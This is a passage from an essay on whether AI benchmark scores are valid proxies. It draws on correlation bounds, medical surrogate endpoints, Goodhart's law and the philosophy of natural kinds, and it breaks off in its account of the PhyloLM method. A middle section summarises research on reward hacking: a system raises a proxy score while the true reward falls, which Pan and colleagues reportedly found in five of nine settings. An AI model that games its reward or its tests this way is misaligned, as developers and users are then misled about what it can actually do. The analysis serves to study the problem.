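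It is possible to calculate the worst case. Let a be the proxy, b the intermediate property and c the target, each on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Write r(ab) for the correlation between a and b, and so on. Then a and c each consist of a part that b predicts and a remainder:

a = r(ab) · b + √(1 − r(ab)²) · u

c = r(bc) · b + √(1 − r(bc)²) · v

The remainders u and v also have mean 0 and variance 1, and neither correlates with b. On these scales, a correlation is the average of the product of two variables. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

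r(ac) = r(ab) · r(bc) + √((1 − r(ab)²)(1 − r(bc)²)) · r(uv),

because the terms that pair b with u or v average to zero. The correlation r(uv) can't be lower than −1, so

r(ac) ≥ r(ab) · r(bc) − √((1 − r(ab)²)(1 − r(bc)²)).

The LessWrong post *When is correlation transitive* gives this proof and shows that the bound is tight, meaning that for any values of r(ab) and r(bc), some set of variables reaches it.

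If the two correlations are both 0.7, r(ac) can be as low as 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. If both are 0.9, it is at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. The lower bound is positive only if the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1, so two equal correlations must each be above about 0.71. *Bounds with Imperfect Instruments* (Wiseman and Sørensen, 2017) reports that Langford and colleagues proved the condition on the squares.

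The same bound applies to rank correlations, which are ordinary correlations between ranks. Epoch AI's benchmarks had a median rank correlation of 0.73. If two measures each have that correlation with a third, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.07. A correlation of 0.62 puts a random pair of models in the right order only about 71% of the time, if scores follow a bell curve.

The worst case is unusual, though. *When is correlation transitive* also shows that, if nothing else is known about the variables, the expected value of r(ac) is the product r(ab) · r(bc), or 0.49 for two correlations of 0.7. Knowing how the variables affect each other can improve this estimate. A chain is unreliable when the intermediate property is a common effect of the other two, like the user ratings that depend on both accuracy and friendliness. If the intermediate property instead causes both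 of the others, and nothing else connects them, r(ac) equals the product in a linear model.

Ability benchmarks correlate more strongly than the product rule suggests. Two links of 0.73 would give an expected correlation of 0.53, but the benchmarks typically correlate at 0.73 because of the general factor. A chain from one ability test to another is therefore fairly reliable. There is less reason to trust a chain that ends in conduct, such as caution or honesty, since conduct may not follow the general factor.

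The calculation also assumes that all the correlations describe the same population. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) explores how to use such ranges to connect variables from different studies. This is risky with AI models, because a correlation of 0.9 among models from 2019 to 2025 may come mostly from their different ages, and it can't simply be combined with a correlation measured among models released this year.

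### When the rest of the profile adds nothing

A score is sufficient for predicting an outcome if the rest of the profile doesn't improve the prediction once the score is known. In symbols, for an outcome Y,

P(Y | score, profile) = P(Y | score).

Being sufficient to predict an outcome is a stronger condition than correlating highly with it. On the invented medical line, models A and B both have an accuracy of 80%, but A would give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and B only 1. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict the number of wrong answers, but it can be predicted by multiplying the share of questions a model can't answer by its guessing rate.

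For any yes-or-no outcome, some sufficient score exists, because the best estimate of that outcome's probability from the whole profile is one number. But each outcome may need a different score. The medical line would do better with D than with A, while the programmer with automatic checks would do better with A. A headline score would have to be close to sufficient for many outcomes at once.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades, because waiting for patients to recover or die makes trials slow and expensive. They often measure a "surrogate endpoint" instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. If a trial finds no effect of treatment on the surrogate, that must be a valid test of whether the treatment has no effect on the true endpoint. Prentice turned this into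 two main conditions, which take a simple form if Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

Under the first condition, once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received doesn't improve the prediction of the true endpoint. The second requires the surrogate to carry some information about the true endpoint. The first condition matters more. The chance of death under a treatment is the sum, over every possible value of the surrogate, of the chance of that value multiplied by the chance of death given that value. The first condition means that the treatment doesn't change the chance of death given the surrogate's value, so if it also doesn't change the chance of each value, it can't change the death rate.

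Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding this is. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of "advanced" cancer as a surrogate for deaths. Their definition of "advanced" has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, and narrow enough that screening makes no further difference to the risk among women inside it.

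The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known case of a surrogate that failed. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that ventricular arrhythmias, abnormal rhythms in the heart's lower chambers, are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed these arrhythmias, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with severe symptoms or life-threatening arrhythmias before anyone had tested whether they reduced deaths. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them.

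The trial recruited heart attack survivors whose arrhythmias the drugs could suppress. It randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Arrhythmia itself killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, and later found that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

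Prentice's first condition rules out such a result. If the risk of death had depended only on the arrhythmias doctors were counting, suppressing them would have reduced deaths. The drugs must have affected survival in some other way, which the trial did not identify. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases like this, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but still makes outcomes worse.

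A measure that correlates with an outcome is not necessarily a good surrogate for it, as Fleming and DeMets point out. The measure may be a symptom that plays no part in causing the outcome, or it may lie on only one of several paths from the disease to the outcome. A treatment may also have side effects that affect the outcome without acting through the measure. In 50 trials of treatments that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. A later trial of simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Cholesterol was therefore a good guide to the benefit of simvastatin, though it had been misleading for the earlier treatments as a group.

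Prentice defined a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared. For AI models, the "treatment" is whatever a developer does to raise a score. A maths benchmark might be a good surrogate for usefulness in engineering when developers raise scores by making models larger, but a bad one when they do so by training on thousands of similar problems. The same question arises for laws that use the amount of training computation as a proxy for danger.

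Few proxies will meet Prentice's criterion exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of medical surrogates, calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A buyer can apply a looser test by checking how much the rest of the profile improves predictions for models that weren't used to build the score. If the improvement is too small to change any of the buyer's decisions, the score is good enough for making them.

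### Goodhart's law

A proxy can be accurate until people start choosing by it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that several central banks targeted financial measures that had a stable relationship to inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down.

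El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study when this happens. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. If the error is independent of the goal and its standard deviation is ε times as large as the goal's, the correlation between M and G is 1/√(1 + ε²). They then ask what happens to G among the options with the highest values of M.

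The answer depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare in each. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), values ten standard deviations from the mean practically never occur. In a power-law distribution, each doubling in size makes a value rarer by only a fixed factor, so enormous values occasionally occur.

Selecting models by a measure M is fairly harmless when both the true quality G and the measurement error are normally distributed. Suppose M and G have a correlation of 0.9, and a buyer picks the model with the highest M out of 100. Its expected true quality is about 2.26 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.51 for the model that is really best. The correlation between M and G weakens among the top scorers, but models with a higher M still have a higher G on average.

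Large, rare errors are much more dangerous. Imagine 1,000 models whose true accuracy is spread evenly from 0% to 90%. Ten of them, scattered across the range, saw the test answers in training and score 100%. The rest score exactly their true accuracy. The correlation between score and true accuracy is 0.97, but the score is a poor guide to which models are best, because the top ten are all models that saw the answers.

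| Selection by score | Average true accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 models | 45% |
| Top 100 | 82% |
| Top 10 | 45% |

In the invented example, moderate selection works well, but extreme selection is no better than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a bounded goal and errors that follow a power law. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal rises and then falls back to the average. Errors in percentage scores can't be unlimited in size, but ten large errors are enough to produce the effect in the invented example.

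El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting too small a fraction of the options can be counterproductive, and that the threshold depends on the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is almost half the options, and safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are too pessimistic as a general rule. They don't apply when errors are normally distributed, and in one of the paper's own examples, where the goal and the error both follow power laws, harm begins only when selection is far stricter than this. Without knowing the tails of the distributions, nobody can tell from a correlation alone how strictly it is safe to select on a measure.

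### When errors depend on the goal

Errors may also be larger for worse models. If the ten models that had seen the answers all came from the weakest third, the top ten would have an average true accuracy of 15%, and choosing by score would be much worse than choosing at random. This could happen if developers with weak models have the most to gain from training on test questions.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They call the Goodhart effect "benign" if the measure becomes less informative among the top options but the goal still reaches its maximum, "weak" if the goal stays below its maximum, and "strong" if the goal falls to its minimum. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign whatever the correlation between them.

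In their example with heavy-tailed errors, the largest errors tend to occur when the goal is low, so selecting for high values of M instead pushes the goal down to zero, its minimum. A lighter tail is not always safer when the error depends on the goal. In this example, it makes the goal fall faster, because a huge error is then an even stronger sign that the goal is low.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommendation system in which people get used to what the system shows them. The measure underestimates how strongly this changes their preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. The example is artificial, but it shows why a test on fixed data can miss problems that arise only when a system changes its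 users' behaviour.

### Proxies that nobody can exploit

Goodhart's law is a greater threat when people can create new options than when they choose among existing ones. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to train an AI system on a proxy for the true reward function, which assigns value to what the system does. They call a proxy "hackable" if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies (rules for how the system acts) in opposite orders, so that a system could improve on the proxy while getting worse by the true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

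One of the paper's examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. A higher score then requires cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for the value lost if the kitchen is left dirty.

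The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with a probability of 60% and does nothing else. Its expected value is 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A second policy cleans the attic with a probability of 50% and always cleans the kitchen, so its expected value is 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true reward.

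Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness.

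By contrast, if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy. This proxy is not constant, and it does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so the proxy somebody actually uses may still be hackable.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if it misorders only two policies that differ trivially, or two that training would never reach. Training on a hackable proxy could therefore go wrong, but it won't necessarily. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

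### Fixed lists and new models

A published list of models is a finite set, and an unhackable proxy for it is easy to imagine, such as the true ranking with two neighbouring models tied. A real benchmark is unhackable for the list if it puts no pair of models in the wrong order. A buyer can check this for the few models that matter by testing them on the real task. Using the benchmark to choose among finished models doesn't change them, so the buyer's main risk is the kind of selection error that put the models with leaked answers on top.

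When developers train models towards the benchmark and choose which ones to add to the list partly by their scores, they change what Prentice calls the treatment. Agreement between the benchmark and the target among last year's models is then weaker evidence that the two agree among this year's.

The linearity argument also applies to benchmarks. If a model answers question j correctly with probability pⱼ, its expected benchmark score is the average of pⱼ over the test questions, and its true value to a user is a weighted sum of pⱼ over everything the user might ask. Both are linear in the probabilities. A developer who could adjust each probability separately could therefore always raise the benchmark score while lowering the true value, unless the two sets of weights were proportional.

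Real training affects many questions at once. If every improvement raised the probability of success on all of them together, the possible models would lie along a single path from worse to better, and it would be safe to train towards any benchmark that tracked progress along it. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" world. In its "contingent" world, benchmark scores can rise without any improvement in untested abilities. A strong general factor could appear in either world, so finding one doesn't show that training towards a headline score is safe.

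### When more measures help

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures without combining them into a single score. One of their examples is England's health service, which set targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to emergency care, and others kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were. A second measure, such as the number of cancelled operations, would have exposed part of the problem.

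Thomas and Uminsky quote the management writer Andrew Likierman, who argues that it is much harder to game several measures at once than to game one. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, replaced billable hours with seven criteria as the basis for bonuses, including quality of work and integrity. But a developer who knows which ten benchmarks an index will include can train for all ten. A weighted sum of ten proxies is also still a single proxy, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to it as well.

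Adding measures helps most when their errors are independent. If K measures each equal the goal plus an independent error of the same size, the correlation between their average and the goal is

1/√(1 + ε²/K).

If four measures each correlate with the goal at 0.7 and their errors are independent, their average correlates with it at 0.89. If the measures share half of their error variance, the correlation cannot exceed 0.81, however many are averaged. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest that combining proxies could make them more robust. For AI benchmarks, the gain will be smaller if the new tests have the same format as the old ones, since Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format affected correlations more than sharing a concept did.

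Using several independent measures also limits how much one leaked test can distort a model's overall score. If a model with a true accuracy of 45% was trained on the answers to one of five tests and scores 100% on it, its average rises to 56%, still well below a model with a true accuracy of 90%, and its median stays at 45%. If it was trained on the answers to all five, averaging doesn't help.

A new measure can also help by covering something valuable that the existing ones miss, as rewarding a second room did for the cleaning robot. Counting deaths revealed that the heart drugs were killing people, which more ways of counting arrhythmias wouldn't have done. For AI models, a first measure of guessing is more likely to reveal a harmful side effect of training than a fourth reasoning test. Reporting the new measure separately makes the side effect easier to see, because an average that gives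 guessing little weight could go up even if training raised accuracy from 80% to 85% and guessing from 10% to 40%.

Developers have no reason to train for a measure that nobody rewards, so it is less likely to be corrupted. Many of the signs that define a behavioural family, such as habits of style, are currently unrewarded. If buyers began to treat membership of a cautious family as evidence of caution, a developer could copy the family's style without making its model more careful. Keeping test questions secret gives some protection to measures that are rewarded, because developers can't train on the exact answers, though they can still train on similar questions.

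## What makes a classification natural

A group of AI models is useful if a buyer can infer something from a model's membership that nobody has measured yet. Otherwise, the group's name is only shorthand for the features used to form it. Botanists had the same problem in the eighteenth century, when travellers were sending home thousands of unfamiliar plants and botanists had not agreed which features to sort them by.

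### One feature or many

The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus published his "sexual system" in 1735. It sorted flowering plants mainly by their stamens (the male organs) and then by their pistils (the female organs). Anyone who could count these parts could use it. But sage has two stamens and mint has four, so the system separated these closely related plants and put sage in a class with lilac. Linnaeus knew his system was artificial, meaning that it sorted plants by a convenient feature, and he hoped a natural one would replace it.

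In *Familles des plantes* (1763), the French botanist Michel Adanson proposed finding natural groups by arranging plants separately for each organ or feature, then grouping those that fall together in most of the arrangements. Five arrangements are enough to show how this works for sage, mint and lilac.

| Feature | Plants that fall together |
|---|---|
| Number of stamens | Sage and lilac |
| Shape of stem | Sage and mint (square) |
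| Type of fruit | Sage and mint (four small nuts) |
| Scent of leaves | Sage and mint (aromatic) |
| Position of leaves | All three (opposite pairs) |

Sage is grouped with mint in four single-feature arrangements and with lilac in two, so it belongs with mint. Adanson made 65 such arrangements, but he seems to have recognised many of his plant families by eye and to have used the arrangements partly to show how often single features mislead.

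A headline score has the same advantages and the same weakness as counting stamens. Adanson's method doesn't always give an answer, though. It produces a tie for the four invented models A to D, because the two accuracy columns pair A with B and the two conduct columns pair A with C.

### Features that nobody used

In 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell proposed testing whether a classification is natural by checking whether a different set of features produces the same groups. If botanists get the same groups when they sort plants by flowers as when they sort them by leaves and seeds, the groups probably reflect more than the botanists' choice of features.

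AI models could partly pass this test without forming any groups. Maths and coding scores tend to rise together, so splitting models into a stronger and a weaker half by either score would give similar halves, even if the models were spread smoothly along a scale.

John Stuart Mill's 1843 test of a natural classification is how much the members of each group have in common. As the philosopher Khalidi recounts in *Naturalizing Kinds*, Mill considered Linnaeus's classes of little use because plants with the same number of stamens and pistils seldom share much else. In an extreme case, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), Mill remarked that white things don't form a natural kind, since snow, chalk and swans share little beyond their whiteness. He contrasted such classes with "real kinds" such as phosphorus, which have so many common properties that chemists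 will always have more to discover.

Nobody can check Mill's condition that the members of a group share an inexhaustible list of properties, and the American philosopher C. S. Peirce thought one further shared property was enough. Khalidi replaces Mill's condition with two others. The shared properties must matter to the science concerned, and they must not follow logically from the definition of the group. Models released on a Tuesday probably don't meet these conditions, but models that score above 80% in maths do to some extent, because they also tend to be good at coding.

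Philosophers call a category "projectible" if membership supports predictions about other features. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, gives the example of beryllium. Someone who knows that a sample is beryllium can predict, without heating it, that it will melt at 1,560 kelvin. The standard for a behavioural family should be higher, because a model's headline score already predicts a good deal. Knowing the model's family should improve on predictions made from its score alone, and it should do so for behaviours that were not used to form the families.

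### The ugly duckling theorem

Adanson's method relies on counting similarities. In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that counting alone can't show which things belong together. If every possible predicate (anything that is either true or false of an object) counts equally, any two objects are as similar as any other two, so an ugly duckling and a swan have as much in common as two swans.

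The proof is short for three objects, such as the hypothetical models A, B and C. A and B are accurate, and A and C often guess. Predicates that are true of the same models count as one, so there are 2³ = 8 distinct predicates.

| True of | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Gets every maths question right |
| A | Accurate and guesses frequently |
| B | Doesn't guess frequently |
| C | Not accurate |
| A and B | Accurate |
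| A and C | Guesses frequently |
| B and C | Accurate or guesses frequently, but not both |
| A, B and C | Is a language model |

With three models, every pair shares exactly two predicates, one true of only that pair and one true of all three. With n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, because a predicate true of both can be either true or false of each of the others.

There is no logical reason to exclude the predicate that B and C share, even though it looks contrived. Suppose someone invents the word "lopsided" for models that are accurate or guess frequently but not both, and treats "accurate" and "lopsided" as the basic features. Guessing frequently is then the contrived predicate, because it means being accurate or lopsided but not both.

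Any grouping by similarity therefore has to give some features more weight than others. People usually do this unknowingly when they choose which columns to include in the table. Under the theorem, some groupings can still be better than others. Frequent guessing might well predict how often a model invents references, while lopsidedness probably predicts nothing of interest. That difference would be a good reason to give guessing more weight, but we need evidence about how models behave to establish it.

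### From similarity to descent

In the 1950s and 1960s the biologists Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath revived Adanson's approach using computers. They recorded many features of each organism, gave them all equal weight and grouped organisms by overall similarity. They hoped that this method, known as phenetics, would make classification objective and repeatable. But the groups depended on which features were chosen and how similarity was calculated, and no independent fact could show which grouping was right.

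Shared descent can make a classification natural. In 1950 the German entomologist Willi Hennig set out cladistics, in which each group consists of an ancestor and all of its descendants. Crocodiles look more like lizards than like birds, but they share a more recent ancestor with birds. The features crocodiles share with lizards, such as scaly skin and four walking legs, were already present in the ancestor of all three animals, and birds have changed more since then, so these features can't be used to tell which lines separated last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biologists no longer regard reptiles as a natural kind, because the group leaves out birds.

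Similarity also misleads when unrelated animals adapt to the same way of life, as whales and fish have done. It can also separate close relatives within a species, such as a queen ant and a worker ant, which differ greatly. *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* argues that theories of species that focus on similarities between individuals can't account for stable differences of this kind. *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* adds that no internal feature of an organism can define its species, because other members may lack that feature or evolve a different one. Even "vertebrate" now refers to a line of descent, and Khalidi points out that it includes some animals without vertebrae.

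Classifying by descent also helps biologists make predictions, because relatives share thousands of inherited features and so tend to be alike even in ways that nobody has studied yet. Lineage should help predict the behaviour of AI models for the same reason, but it is probably a weaker guide. Distillation, merging and further training can all make a model behave unlike its relatives, as with the two Qwen 2.5 models that Ge and colleagues found in different groups.

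### Clusters and their causes

Many categories in science are useful even though they have no strict definition and don't correspond to a complete branch of the tree of life. Khalidi gives the example of fish. Most fish have gills, fins and scales, lay eggs and are cold-blooded, but lungfish breathe air, bluefin tuna are warm-blooded and sharks lack ordinary scales. Fish are a polythetic group, which means that members share many of a set of traits but don't need to have all of them. Biologists still make good predictions using the category.

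The philosopher Richard Boyd explained such categories as homeostatic property clusters. A cluster is a set of properties that often occur together, though a member may lack some of them, and a cause that keeps them together. Either some of the properties make the others more likely, or an underlying mechanism maintains them all, or both. Members of a species continue to share traits because they interbreed, and common descent and a shared environment also help. Among AI models, the cause could be commercial, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers improve many separate abilities at once.

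Khalidi argues that Boyd's requirement of a mechanism is too strict. Electrons all have the same mass, charge and spin, but no known mechanism inside an electron holds these properties together. A single kind can also have several mechanisms. Sex depends mainly on chromosomes in humans and often on temperature in reptiles, yet "female" supports generalisations across both. Khalidi requires only that the properties be causally connected in some way.

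Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, drops the mechanism and requires only stability. If natural selection is splitting a species in two, the main force acting on the species is pulling its properties apart. Doctors and conservationists can still rely on the classification, because the split will take far longer than their work.

Slater distinguishes two kinds of stability in a cluster of properties. In the first, an individual that has the properties tends to keep them. In the second, "cliquish" stability, having some of the properties reliably indicates the rest, whether or not the individual keeps them. Slater compares this to five friends who go everywhere together. Anyone who sees three of them at the shopping centre can expect the other two to be there, however briefly they stay. In a cluster of five properties, P, Q, R, S and T, observing P, Q and R should make S and T likely, and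 observing many other subsets should make the remaining properties likely too.

A behavioural family needs cliquish stability, which means that its behaviours must keep occurring together. An update may turn a reckless model into a cautious one, but the classification still holds if the signs of caution continue to occur together. The families need to last only as long as people are choosing among the models in them. Because Slater's account requires only stability, researchers could use a family before anyone knows what causes it.

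Khalidi cites an argument by the philosopher Olivier Lemeire that clustering may be enough for prediction but not for explanation. Without knowing why traits cluster, it is also hard to tell when the predictions will fail. If two signs of caution occur together only because every developer uses the same training data, a developer who switches to different data could produce a model that shows only one of them.

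### Purposes and conventions

Mill thought that whether a whale counts as a fish depends on the purpose of the classification. Pluralists accept many such classifications. The philosopher John Dupré, for example, defends "promiscuous realism", the view that the world contains countless real divisions and that people's interests determine which ones they use.

Khalidi is also a pluralist but gives priority to classifications whose purpose is to discover and explain. The United Nations' fisheries glossary counts molluscs and crustaceans as fish, along with any other aquatic animal that people harvest. This definition is convenient for fisheries, but there is little more to learn about fish in this sense, because being harvested is part of the definition.

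Two real kinds can also overlap without one containing the other. In Khalidi's example, a lobster larva belongs with honeybee larvae in studies of development and with adult lobsters in studies of descent. Similarly, the version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs has no single true family if its lineage predicts some of its behaviour and its training method predicts the rest.

Conventionalists deny that any classification reflects divisions in nature. A popular comparison is with butchers, who cut up a cow differently in Britain and the United States, though neither way is the correct one. The usual reply is that scientific categories support successful predictions and technologies, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the categories corresponded to nothing real. This is a good reply for chemical elements, but for AI models it works only for families that people have used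 to make successful predictions, and no one has yet done this with a label such as "strict reciprocator".

A category that people invented can also describe something real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts two examples from the philosopher Ian Hacking. The category of child abuse dates from discussions among doctors in Denver in 1961, and investigators have found many real cases. "Satanic ritual abuse" also became a category, but an inquiry into a number of cases reported in Britain found no evidence for any of them.

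Hacking also described a "looping effect", in which people change their behaviour in response to a classification, and the classification may then need revision. AI developers could react in the same way if a report described their models as reckless. Khalidi doesn't think this makes a kind unreal, since dogs are a real kind even though people shaped them through breeding. But evidence for a behavioural family may go out of date once developers know about it.

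### Whether artefacts can form natural kinds

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that many philosophers accept natural kinds of artefact, such as the hand axe and the canoe. On this view, AI models could also form natural kinds, even though they are artefacts. Khalidi considers the word "natural" unfortunate, because the contrast that matters is with arbitrary groups.

Artefacts can belong to a kind because of what they do. Some thermostats use a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and others use an electrical sensor, but they all switch the heating on and off to keep a room at a set temperature. Models with unrelated weights could form a functional kind in the same way if developers trained them for the same job.

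Members of other kinds belong together because of how they came about. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gives three causes of their similarity. Members may be copies of one another or of the same original, arise in response to the same environment, or serve a function that encourages people to make more of them. All three apply to AI models. Developers copy weights and reuse training data, they build for similar users and benchmarks, and they continue the product lines that sell.

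Philosophers disagree about whether the maker's intentions also matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Crawford Elder holds that copied artefacts form kinds independently of anyone's ideas about them. Floor lamps qualify because people keep copying a shape that works, but neckties don't because they have no clear function. Amie Thomasson replies that a kind can be real even if makers' intentions help to define it. The disagreement matters little for predicting behaviour. Even if a developer intends a model to be cautious, only testing can show whether it shares the other behaviours of cautious models.

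AI models could therefore form natural kinds in principle. But the causes Millikan lists also operate in a smooth continuum of models, so their presence doesn't show that distinct kinds exist.

### General intelligence as a cluster

Reynolds, who criticised the equal weights in the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, applies Boyd's theory to intelligence. On this view, general intelligence is a set of abilities together with mechanisms that keep them working when conditions change. For example, a person whose working memory suffers under stress may compensate by concentrating harder or relying on long-term knowledge. An evaluation should therefore test both what a system can do on the day and whether its abilities last.

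Reynolds wants to give more weight to abilities that are causally central. An ability can be central because others depend on it, because damage to it harms the others, or because improving it makes the whole system more stable. The best evidence would come from experiments that weaken one ability and measure the effect on the rest. Until there are such experiments, Reynolds suggests the weights

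wᵢ = λg̃ᵢ + (1 − λ)s̃ᵢ

Here g̃ᵢ is the loading of ability i on the general factor in human tests, and s̃ᵢ is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on ability i. Each sums to 1 across the abilities. The number λ, between 0.6 and 0.9, sets the weight given to the human data.

The example weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. Long-term storage gets only 7%, less than the 10% it has under equal weights. This fits poorly with Reynolds's own argument that storage is essential because a system that can't retain anything can't build on experience. The human loadings are also correlations, so they don't show which abilities are causally central in people, let alone in AI models.

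The profile stability index measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The evaluator first tests it in ten domains, which gives a profile a⁰. The evaluator then changes the conditions, for example by waiting three days, removing the system's tools or rewording the questions, and tests it again. If aʲ is the profile under change j, the correlation between the two profiles is

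rⱼ = corr(a⁰, aʲ).

Averaging correlations directly is statistically awkward, so Reynolds converts them to another scale, averages them there and converts the result back. With m changes,

r̄ = tanh((1/m) Σⱼ arctanh(rⱼ))

pCSI = (1 + r̄)/2.

If two changes give correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, then r̄ is 0.77 and the index is 0.88. Reynolds suggests that 0.85 or more indicates a robust profile and less than 0.3 a very brittle one. But a randomly reshuffled profile has an average correlation of about zero, and so an index of about 0.5. A system would fall below 0.3 only if its strengths tended to become its weaknesses, so the lower threshold would miss most brittle systems.

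The index also does not measure the overall level of performance. If every score halves, the correlation is still 1. Reynolds therefore also reports the average score under the changed conditions divided by the original average, capped at 1. In this case, it would be 0.5. A harder problem to fix is that a system equally good at everything has no pattern of strengths to preserve, so the correlation is undefined. If its scores are nearly equal, noise alone can make the index low. The index is therefore least reliable for the most general systems.

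Two further indices measure whether a system retains what it learns and whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts. Reynolds predicts that systems with poor retention will lose more of their reasoning ability after a 72-hour delay. This seems unlikely for a model with fixed weights, which should reason just as well in a new session three days later even if it remembers nothing. By Reynolds's own criterion, finding no loss in such a model would count against the account of how memory and reasoning are connected.

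Reynolds proposes all of this without testing any models, and the stability figures and thresholds are illustrative. The most useful prediction for buyers is that systems with similar total scores but different stability will diverge in real use within six months, for example in their success on long tasks. If this proved true, it would be a reason to report stability next to the total score. It would not be evidence that models form families, because Reynolds's cluster consists of abilities within one system.

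## Finding families in model behaviour

Biologists can rarely watch one species split into two, so they infer descent from the DNA of living organisms. Researchers have adapted these methods to AI models, because many developers keep a model's training secret but let anyone see its outputs. The methods recover many known lineages. Showing that models form distinct groups is harder, because the groups depend on which outputs a researcher compares, and models can acquire behaviours from one another without sharing an ancestor.

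### PhyloLM: prompts as genes

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024), an early method of this kind, compares language models the way geneticists compare populations. A gene can come in several variants, called alleles, and closely related populations tend to carry the same alleles at similar rates. PhyloLM treats each prompt as a gene, each completion as an allele and each model as a population. A model counts as a population because it can complete the same prompt differently each time.

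The prompts are fragments of maths and coding solutions, cut off at a random point between the 20th and 100th characters. They have to allow different completions, because a prompt that every model would complete the same way, such as "May the force be with", can't be used to tell models apart. Different models also divide text into different units, called tokens, so Yax and colleagues compare only the first four characters of each completion.

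Suppose two models each complete the prompt "Adding the two equations" 32 times.

| Completion starts with | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "give" | 16 | 8 |
| "yiel" | 8 | 24 |
| "we g" | 8 | 0 |

If P₁(a) and P₂(a) are the shares of completion a for the two models, their similarity on this prompt is

S = Σₐ P₁(a)P₂(a) / √(Σₐ P₁(a)² · Σₐ P₂(a)²).

The top line is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0, or 0.3125. The sums of squares are 0.375 for Model 1 and 0.625 for Model 2, so the bottom line is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. The similarity is therefore 0.65. It would be 1 if Model 1 gave each completion as often as Model 2 did, and 0 if they had no completions in common.

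With many prompts, each of the three sums covers all the prompts before the division. Prompts that nearly always get the same completion from a model therefore count for more. If both models always gave the same completion to a second prompt, the overall similarity would be 1.3125/√(1.375 × 1.625), or 0.88, while the plain average of the two prompts' similarities, 0.65 and 1, is 0.82.

The distance between two models is

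D = −ln S,

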